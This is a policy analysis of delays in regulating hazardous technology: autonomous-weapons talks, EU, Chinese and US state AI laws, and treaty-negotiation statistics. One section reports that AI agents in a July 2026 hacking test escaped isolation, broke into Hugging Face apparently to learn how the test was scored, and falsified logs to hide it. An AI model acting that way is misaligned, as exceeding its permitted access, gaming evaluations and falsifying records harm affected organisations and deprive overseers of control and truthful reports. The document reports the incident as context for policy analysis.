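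The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, took up autonomous weapons in 2023. On 1 November that year its First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, passed a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). A second resolution, passed by a similar margin in 2024, arranged talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In December 2025 the full Assembly passed a third by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). None of these resolutions creates a legal duty for states.

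In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said Guterres had wanted a binding instrument "negotiated and even concluded" by the end of 2026 (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). Governments have missed the deadline on either reading.

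### What the governments want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty at the November 2026 conference. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, lists 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for an instrument, which commits them to less than supporting a binding one. Few of these states want to ban every autonomous weapon. The coalition and the ICRC would both ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict or control, and would restrict the rest.

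Russia argues that existing law on armed conflict is enough. It voted against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and led the opposition at the 2026 conference.

**The United States** also opposes a binding treaty, but has been more willing to discuss other rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the states that voted against the 2024 resolution or abstained, and the United States is not among them. At the 2026 conference, US delegates said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that same week, but the delegates still would not accept a binding protocol.

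India voted against the first resolution and abstained on the second. Its diplomats have said that the Convention is the right place for the talks and that a binding treaty would be premature.

**China** abstained both times, but Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol in 2026. China may have to give up little by supporting one. In 2018 it proposed a definition that covered only weapons that no human could stop once they had started, which armies have little reason to want.

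European governments were divided. Britain, France and Germany, which all develop military AI, preferred a non-binding agreement.

Russia is right that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and requires whoever uses them to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But the law largely leaves each government to judge its own weapons, and a commander cannot easily judge whether an attack is proportionate without knowing what the weapon will hit. Governments also evidently thought a specific ban on blinding lasers was worth adding, even though they already had a general rule against causing unnecessary suffering.

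### The conference of November 2026

The Convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept.

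The talks ended on 21 November with members agreeing to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. Nakamitsu and the Swiss president of the conference called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Both reactions are fair, since members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, but Russia can still block whatever they draft.

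The main cause of this delay is that a few military powers expect to gain from the weapons and have not given their consent, as with the Baruch Plan in 1946. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "diplomats are very slow", but the seven proposing countries wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. That timetable is ambitious but possible, since the experts had already agreed on many of the elements.

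Even if states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028, they would still have to ratify it before it took effect. The protocol on blinding lasers took 2.8 years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the new protocol would take effect in the autumn of 2031, more than 17 years after the first meeting, and would bind only the states that accepted it.

The majority could negotiate elsewhere. Norway and other countries did this for cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives. They opened talks in February 2007 and signed a treaty in December 2008, which was in force by August 2010. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. The same route would probably produce a treaty on autonomous weapons within a few years, but without the countries that matter most.

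Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts, though not on a large scale. The longer governments wait, the more armies will build their plans around such weapons, making agreement harder.

### Counting a delay that has not ended

The delay for autonomous weapons is already 12.5 years, counted from the first meeting in May 2014 to November 2026, and its final length is unknown. Statisticians call this a censored observation because it gives only a minimum value. Wedd's figure of more than 40 months for prompt injection is another example.

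Leaving such cases out makes the average too low, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Take the total delays for three treaties and add autonomous weapons:

| Case | Years | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 6.6 | Yes |
| Ozone layer | 6.9 | Yes |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 11.4 | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | 12.5 so far | No |

The three finished cases took an average of 8.3 years (24.9 ÷ 3). Adding autonomous weapons as a fourth case raises the average to at least 9.4 years (37.4 ÷ 4), the figure if a binding treaty took effect tomorrow. If a protocol entered into force in autumn 2031, the average would be 10.6 years.

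A common way to estimate the average delay when some cases are unfinished is to divide the total years of waiting across all cases by the number that finished. That gives 37.4 ÷ 3, or about 12.5 years, which is about 50% longer than the average for the finished cases alone. The match with the delay so far for autonomous weapons is a coincidence. The method assumes that a law is equally likely to arrive in any year, which is doubtful because disasters and elections can suddenly change the odds.

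The median, or middle value, does not depend on any such assumption. It is 6.9 years for the three finished cases. Including autonomous weapons raises it to about 9 years, halfway between 6.9 and 11.4, however long those talks last.

The result also depends on which unfinished cases go on the list. Talks on inspections for biological weapons began in January 1995 and have produced nothing binding in almost 32 years. Adding this case raises the estimated average from 12.5 years to about 23, but the median only to 11.4. The median is therefore safer for a short list, especially since some of these laws may never come, in which case the average has no final value.

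Counting an unfinished case as though it had just ended can also mislead. If governments took up a new hazard two years ago, recording a two-year delay would lower the average, even though the final delay will be longer by an unknown amount.

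## AI so far: laws, talks and incidents up to December 2026

Whether AI counts as another unfinished case depends on which end point is used. The European Union, China and California already have binding rules for advanced AI systems. But formal talks on a treaty about catastrophic risk have not begun, and most of the existing rules require developers to write plans and report accidents without limiting what they may build.

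The warning is much older than any of these laws. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines and might not stay under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), but hardly any legislators took up either man's warning.

### ChatGPT, the extinction statement or the July attack

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and lawmakers responded within months. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021 that sorted systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for models that people could use for nearly anything. Member states had begun to fill that gap before ChatGPT's release, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models. Chinese regulators published draft rules in April 2023. In Washington, a Senate subcommittee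 questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, and he suggested licensing the most capable models. But most of the concern was about false information, copyright, jobs and, in China, political content.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. A California state senator introduced a bill on that kind of harm in February 2024.

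For catastrophic risk, the best starting date is therefore that of the May 2023 statement. Readers who prefer to count from an act of governments can use the Bletchley declaration, which shortens the delays by five months.

Concern faded afterwards. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, leaders talked mostly about investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. In a November 2026 report, AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI, described the same shift from safety to economic benefits. Its researchers found that the talks since Bletchley had made no progress and that the resulting declarations had no legal force, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026).

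Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. A week later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were probably its own. They came from a hacking test that should have kept them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. VOA reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

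The attack came too late to count as the start of salience. It gave worried officials a real break-in to point to, where earlier they had relied mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests. It may not have been a risk awareness moment in Guest's sense. Some companies paused parts of their work, but no government has used the attack to impose a burdensome limit on all developers.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 3.3 years after the Commission proposed it and 14 months after the extinction statement. Its bans on a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, applied from February 2025. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

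The Act touches catastrophic risk through its category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, names four risks to examine:

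- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

These are legal duties, but they mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. It is less certain how far they apply to a model that a company is still testing in-house, and the July attack began in a test.

The Act's largest section sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and border control, and has little to do with catastrophe. Those duties were due to start in August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The amending law entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most high-risk duties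 now start on 2 December 2027, 6.6 years after the Act was proposed, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, 7.3 years after the proposal.

### China's eight months

China's government introduced binding rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, before any other large government did. Its regulators published a draft on 11 April 2023 and the final Interim Measures that July. The rules took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT came out.

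The same regulators had finished rules on recommendation algorithms in late 2021 and on synthetic images and audio in late 2022. The new measures reused the system of security assessments and registration from those rules. Government agencies wrote the measures and could do so without going through the legislature.

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public in China must keep illegal and politically forbidden content out of its answers and use lawful training data. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they do little about catastrophic risk, since a dangerous model can do harm before its developer releases it. They are good evidence that a government can regulate a new AI product within a year when it already knows what it wants to control.

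### California, New York and the other states

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in under seven months.

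Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but a weak reason to leave the largest models without rules too.

Newsom appointed a panel of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator that left out the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety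 concerns.

Because of the veto, California got its law about a year later and without the stricter half of the original bill. SB 53 also has a gap that matters after July. Most of its definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company could argue that a break-in that hurt nobody did not qualify.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act also covers catastrophic risk and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at the developers of the largest models.

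Other states have weakened their rules. Colorado passed a broad act on AI discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a law that relies more on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, believes the replacement removes many safety and testing requirements.

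Utah's bill resembled California's and would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and former Google employee. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

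The letter was part of a longer campaign by the Trump administration against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. None of this repeals a state law, but it does make legislators in a small state think harder before passing one.

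### The Council of Europe convention

One AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began negotiating it in April 2022 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. That took 2.4 years, slightly less time than the treaties on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons took. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day.

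The convention requires members to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have a way to assess risks to those values and must consider whether to ban certain uses. The convention has no specific provisions on catastrophe and does not cover national defence. Members may also exempt activities that protect national security, and can choose how to apply the principles to private companies.

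The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. No state appears to have ratified it by the end of 2025, so it cannot have entered into force before May 2026, 20 months after signature. The Council's treaty office keeps the current count of ratifications.

### Measuring the laws

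| Measure | Duties on advanced models apply from | Years from ChatGPT | Years from the extinction statement | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Hardly |
| EU AI Act, duties | August 2025 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, fines | August 2026 | 3.7 | 3.2 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4.1 | 3.6 | Yes |

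These delays are much shorter than the 6.6 to 11.4 years for the finished treaties. Some of the difference arises because a legislature doesn't need foreign governments' consent. The EU also had a bill under consideration two years before the extinction statement, so counting from May 2023 understates how long it took. The laws also require rather little. A company that publishes its plans, follows them and reports its accidents can comply with SB 53 while training a model of any size.

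### What an executive can do in days

Governments have moved much faster when they already had the legal power to act. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national defence supplies, to make companies report their largest training runs and safety test results. This requirement took effect within 90 days. It ended when President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

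The Trump administration went further in June 2026, when it reportedly forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) identifies them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stayed suspended for several weeks. Anthropic had published its safety report on the two models on 9 June. Capacity reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for American leadership on AI before the G7 five days after the order, so officials probably acted within days of the release.

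A 2018 act lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive technology, and the department can impose that requirement on a single company by letter, without asking for public comment. No AI law passed since ChatGPT's release has affected a leading developer so abruptly.

Anthropic said it thought the restrictions were unwarranted. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that American officials recognised the danger of such models but called the move "strictly nationalist". His criticism is partly fair, since export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners and do little about an accident at home. Fortune describes two months in which the administration restricted some models and released others with few rules and little transparency. Officials have not published a standard that companies could prepare for or other governments could copy.

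Commerce acted quickly again in November, and this action, too, was about competition with China. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive at Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Eighteen days later the department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the chronology. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

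### After July: an accord and an appeal

The administration's main response to the danger of accidents was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

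Eight days earlier, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had launched an international appeal. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined when it was published, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government said 21 countries and the European Commission had joined, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa were among them.

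The influence of the summer's incidents is plain in the text. The leaders wrote that capable systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They wanted three things, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes in detail:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and let independent evaluators see enough to judge the risks.
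- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when models pass certain levels of capability.

Støre compared the proposed international body to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The IAEA took more than three years to set up, even with both superpowers taking part.

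The United States and China, today's leading AI powers, did not sign the world leaders' appeal for global oversight of frontier AI. Britain and France were also missing from the list in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), which adds that the appeal creates no agency, thresholds or testing system. The day after the appeal's launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

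Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected from the other side, saying that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and companies can carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument. He is right about the speed, as the export-control order shows. But anti-hacking laws usually require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that against a company whose agents escaped from a test. Punishing a company afterwards also does little to remedy a catastrophe.

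In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported. A few weeks before that deadline, governments had not opened formal negotiations on any red lines, and the separate talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a treaty.

### Washington and Beijing

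China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had just held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. At a summit in Washington in the week of the announcement, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

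An incident channel is a modest goal, much like the 1986 convention on early notification, but its details would still have to be worked out. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, so the delay in Congress could also delay the diplomacy.

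The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only a "major military operation", which would let an army automate a great deal.

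None of the written statements after the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi's governments both put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding is broader, but no public text shows what either side accepted.

The leaders discussed AI in November, as planned, but accounts of the meeting describe no separate session of the official dialogue and no working incident channel. The two presidents may get another chance at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

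Few analysts expect much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes joint action very difficult. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem in 1946. But the early AI channel requires neither side to give anything up, which is probably why the two governments could agree on it.

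### Congress

The FRONTIER Act was the bill that came closest to a federal safety law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. They had already circulated a draft law on AI on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so legislators had a text to work from, much as they did with thalidomide.

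The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the dispute has been over a clause that would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Companies want one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

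The companies' case would be stronger if the federal rules were already in place. If a law displaced SB 53 before federal agencies had written and begun to enforce their own rules, developers could have fewer binding duties than they have now.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Trahan then began rewriting the bill, and published an outline on 19 November. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

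More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess incidents and advise Congress on how to respond to them. But some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

The AI measures most likely to become federal law before the new year were restrictions on chip exports. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such restrictions might slow Chinese developers, but they would not impose any safety duties on American ones.

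By 2 December, 144 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, Congress had passed no law in response. It had passed one within 87 days of the thalidomide story and within 45 days of the attacks of 2001. Both laws followed deaths or injuries to children, and the July attack caused neither. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. Her party will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 if every senator votes.

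## What the cases and the treaty datasets show together

The EU and California put duties on the developers of advanced AI two to three years after the extinction statement. That was faster than most treaties but slower than the laws that followed disasters. The table lists the main cases by total delay, with the unfinished AI treaty last. A dash means a legislature or agency acted without treaty talks.

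| Measure | Warning | Salience | Negotiating time | Total delay | Triggering event | Original aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 on terrorism | Decades earlier | September 2001 | Under 17 days | 17 days | Attacks of 11 September | Partly |
| US Patriot Act | Decades earlier | September 2001 | – | 45 days | The same attacks | Yes |
| US drug amendments | Late 1961 | July 1962 | – | 87 days | Thalidomide | On safety, but not on prices |
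| Convention on reporting nuclear accidents | By 1985 | April 1986 | 2 months | 6 months | Chernobyl | Yes, but the aim was narrow |
| US licensing of private reactors | No single date | 1953 | – | About 1 year | None | Partly, since the regulator also promoted the industry |
| EU AI Act | 1965 | May 2023 | – | 1.2 years (2.2 to the duties on advanced models) | None | Too early to tell |
| US emergency plans near reactors | December 1978 | March 1979 | – | 1.6 years | Three Mile Island | Yes |
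| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | July 1974 | July 1974 | – | 1.9 years | None | Only in laboratories with federal money |
| Biological Weapons Convention | By 1925 | August 1968 | 2.8 years | 6.6 years | None | Partly, since the Soviet Union cheated |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | January 1982 | 5.7 years | 6.9 years | The ozone hole, though its role is disputed | Yes, after governments tightened it |
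| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1945 | October 1958 | 2.9 years | 11.4 years | China's first test, in part | It limited the spread but not the arsenals |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 2012 | May 2014 | 12.5 years so far | 12.5 years so far | None | No treaty |
| Kyoto Protocol | July 1979 | June 1988 | 6.9 years | 16.7 years | The 1988 drought, weakly | No |
| Treaty on catastrophic AI risk | 1965 | May 2023 | Not begun | 3.5 years so far | The July 2026 attack | No treaty |

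Eight of the finished measures took less than two years and four took more than six. Six of the quick ones needed action by only one government or the EU. The other two, a Security Council order and a treaty on reporting accidents, placed very little burden on the governments that made them. All four of the slow ones were treaties that limited what states or their industries could do.

The gap between the two groups is probably wider in these cases than in general, because people remember the very fast cases and the very important ones. The climate Framework Convention, for example, took 5.7 years. Larger samples of treaties give a better idea of what is normal.

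### What the larger samples add

Gilligan and Simonelli complained in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) that scholars knew very little about what happens during treaty negotiations. They built a dataset of 170 agreements that records how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) uses 168 agreements to test what makes negotiations longer. Oliver Guest, whose AI forecast draws on her data, puts the average at 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature. The treaties on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons took almost exactly that long once negotiators had a full draft.

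Simonelli's main result is that security talks take longer when an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN makes the first proposal, while talks on other subjects take less time. The organisation may not be the cause, since a government that badly wants a security agreement usually proposes it itself, which leaves the UN with the subjects that no powerful country is keen on. Either way, a draft from the US or China would be a better sign for an AI treaty than one from the UN.

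Talks also go faster when the agreement has an end date. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014) found that bargaining lasted twice as long for agreements without an end date, using a random sample of agreements on different subjects. They argue that a government has more reason to hold out for good terms if it will have to live with them indefinitely. But negotiators may put end dates mainly on modest agreements, which would be quick to negotiate anyway. The two weapons treaties do not show the effect. Talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years, took about as long as those on the Biological Weapons Convention, which is permanent.

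An AI agreement with an end date might be easier to sign, but it could expire while the systems were still dangerous. It could instead end once governments have solved the problem, but there are few precedents for that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys the exit terms of the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate. These terms mainly set out how a single state can leave, and none of the treaties lists conditions under which the whole treaty lapses.

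Trade agreements are faster still. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports that 20 bilateral American trade deals took an average of a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years to put into effect. The deal with Jordan took four months to negotiate. These averages cover only talks that succeeded. Between 1980 and 2020, 42% of the trade negotiations that the United States began failed, as did half of Canada's. The two countries spent a combined total of at least 161 years on these negotiations. Guest looked hard for failure rates covering agreements in general and found none.

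The time states take to ratify treaties varies even more than the time they take to negotiate them. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) covers 51 environmental treaties. Half of the states that ratified the Paris Agreement had done so within 328 days of its adoption. For a 1997 convention on shared rivers, reaching the halfway point took 4,812 days, or more than 13 years.

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, found that new environmental treaties took an average of 4.2 years to enter into force for European countries. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years and those on rivers and seas took 5.2. One-party states took almost the same time as democracies, though Korula had expected them to differ because their parliaments did not hold real debates. Her sample had only seven eastern European countries, so she could have missed a modest difference,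 but democratic debate does not look like the main cause of the delay. Korula suspects that rival offices inside the one-party governments slowed the process just as much.

A treaty can enter into force long before most countries have joined. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table from an American nonprofit that works on intellectual property, includes 21 treaties on other subjects. They took a median of 1.9 years and a mean of 3.4 to go from agreement to entry into force. The Montreal Protocol took 1.3 years, the Non-Proliferation Treaty 1.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 3.0. The Kyoto Protocol took much longer, at 7.2 years.

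### Guest's four years

Guest used samples like these to forecast how long an AI agreement would take. The agreement would include the United States and China and would regulate the training of AI models, so that nobody trains one that escapes human control. He used five groups of past agreements and chose a weight for each.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
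| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| All five | 100% | | 4.54 |

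The weighted average is about 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for 41% of that average. Without them, the average falls to about 3.3 years (the other four groups contribute 2.66 years with 80% of the weight, and 2.66 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.3).

There is a good case for leaving out the safeguards agreements, because Guest measures them differently from his other groups. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country without nuclear weapons has to agree with the IAEA on how inspectors will check its nuclear material. Guest counts from the day a country joined the treaty to the day its safeguards agreement came into force, while his other groups run from the start of talks, or the first written proposal, to signature. The 9.4 years therefore include ratification, and probably long stretches when nobody was negotiating.

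But this is also the only group that contains only inspection agreements, and an AI agreement would need inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries about two years at most to conclude these agreements. Even the richer countries, which had already accepted inspection in principle, took more than four times that long on average. It makes more sense to treat the figure as a warning about the delays that can follow signature than to include it in an average of negotiating times.

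Two other groups come from Simonelli's data and together have half the weight. One is a subset of the other, so a security agreement that a great power proposed counts twice. Guest acknowledges that this overlap makes the range of past delays look narrower than it is.

Guest forecasts about four years to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He adjusts down from 4.5 years mainly because he assumes that frightened leaders will hurry, though he also allows for the chance that they will deliberately go slowly to learn which safety measures work before committing. His forecast starts at the risk awareness moment, while his data start at the first formal session, but he expects only months to pass between the two. He thinks it 70% likely that governments would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing it.

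The four years apply only if the two governments negotiate seriously. Guest puts the chance of that at about 40%, even if both countries have had risk awareness moments and advocates push hard for the agreement. He gets this by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to ask for by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

If 3.3 years is the better starting figure, the same adjustment for fear would lower the forecast to about three years. The four slow treaties in the first table took 2.8, 2.9, 5.7 and 6.9 years to negotiate, an average of 4.6. Four cases are too few to settle whether three years or four is the better guess, and both are well inside Guest's interval. His assumption that talks would start within months has one strong precedent. Hiroshima was probably the closest thing in the table to a risk awareness moment, and Baruch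 presented his plan ten months later.

### The years before anyone negotiates

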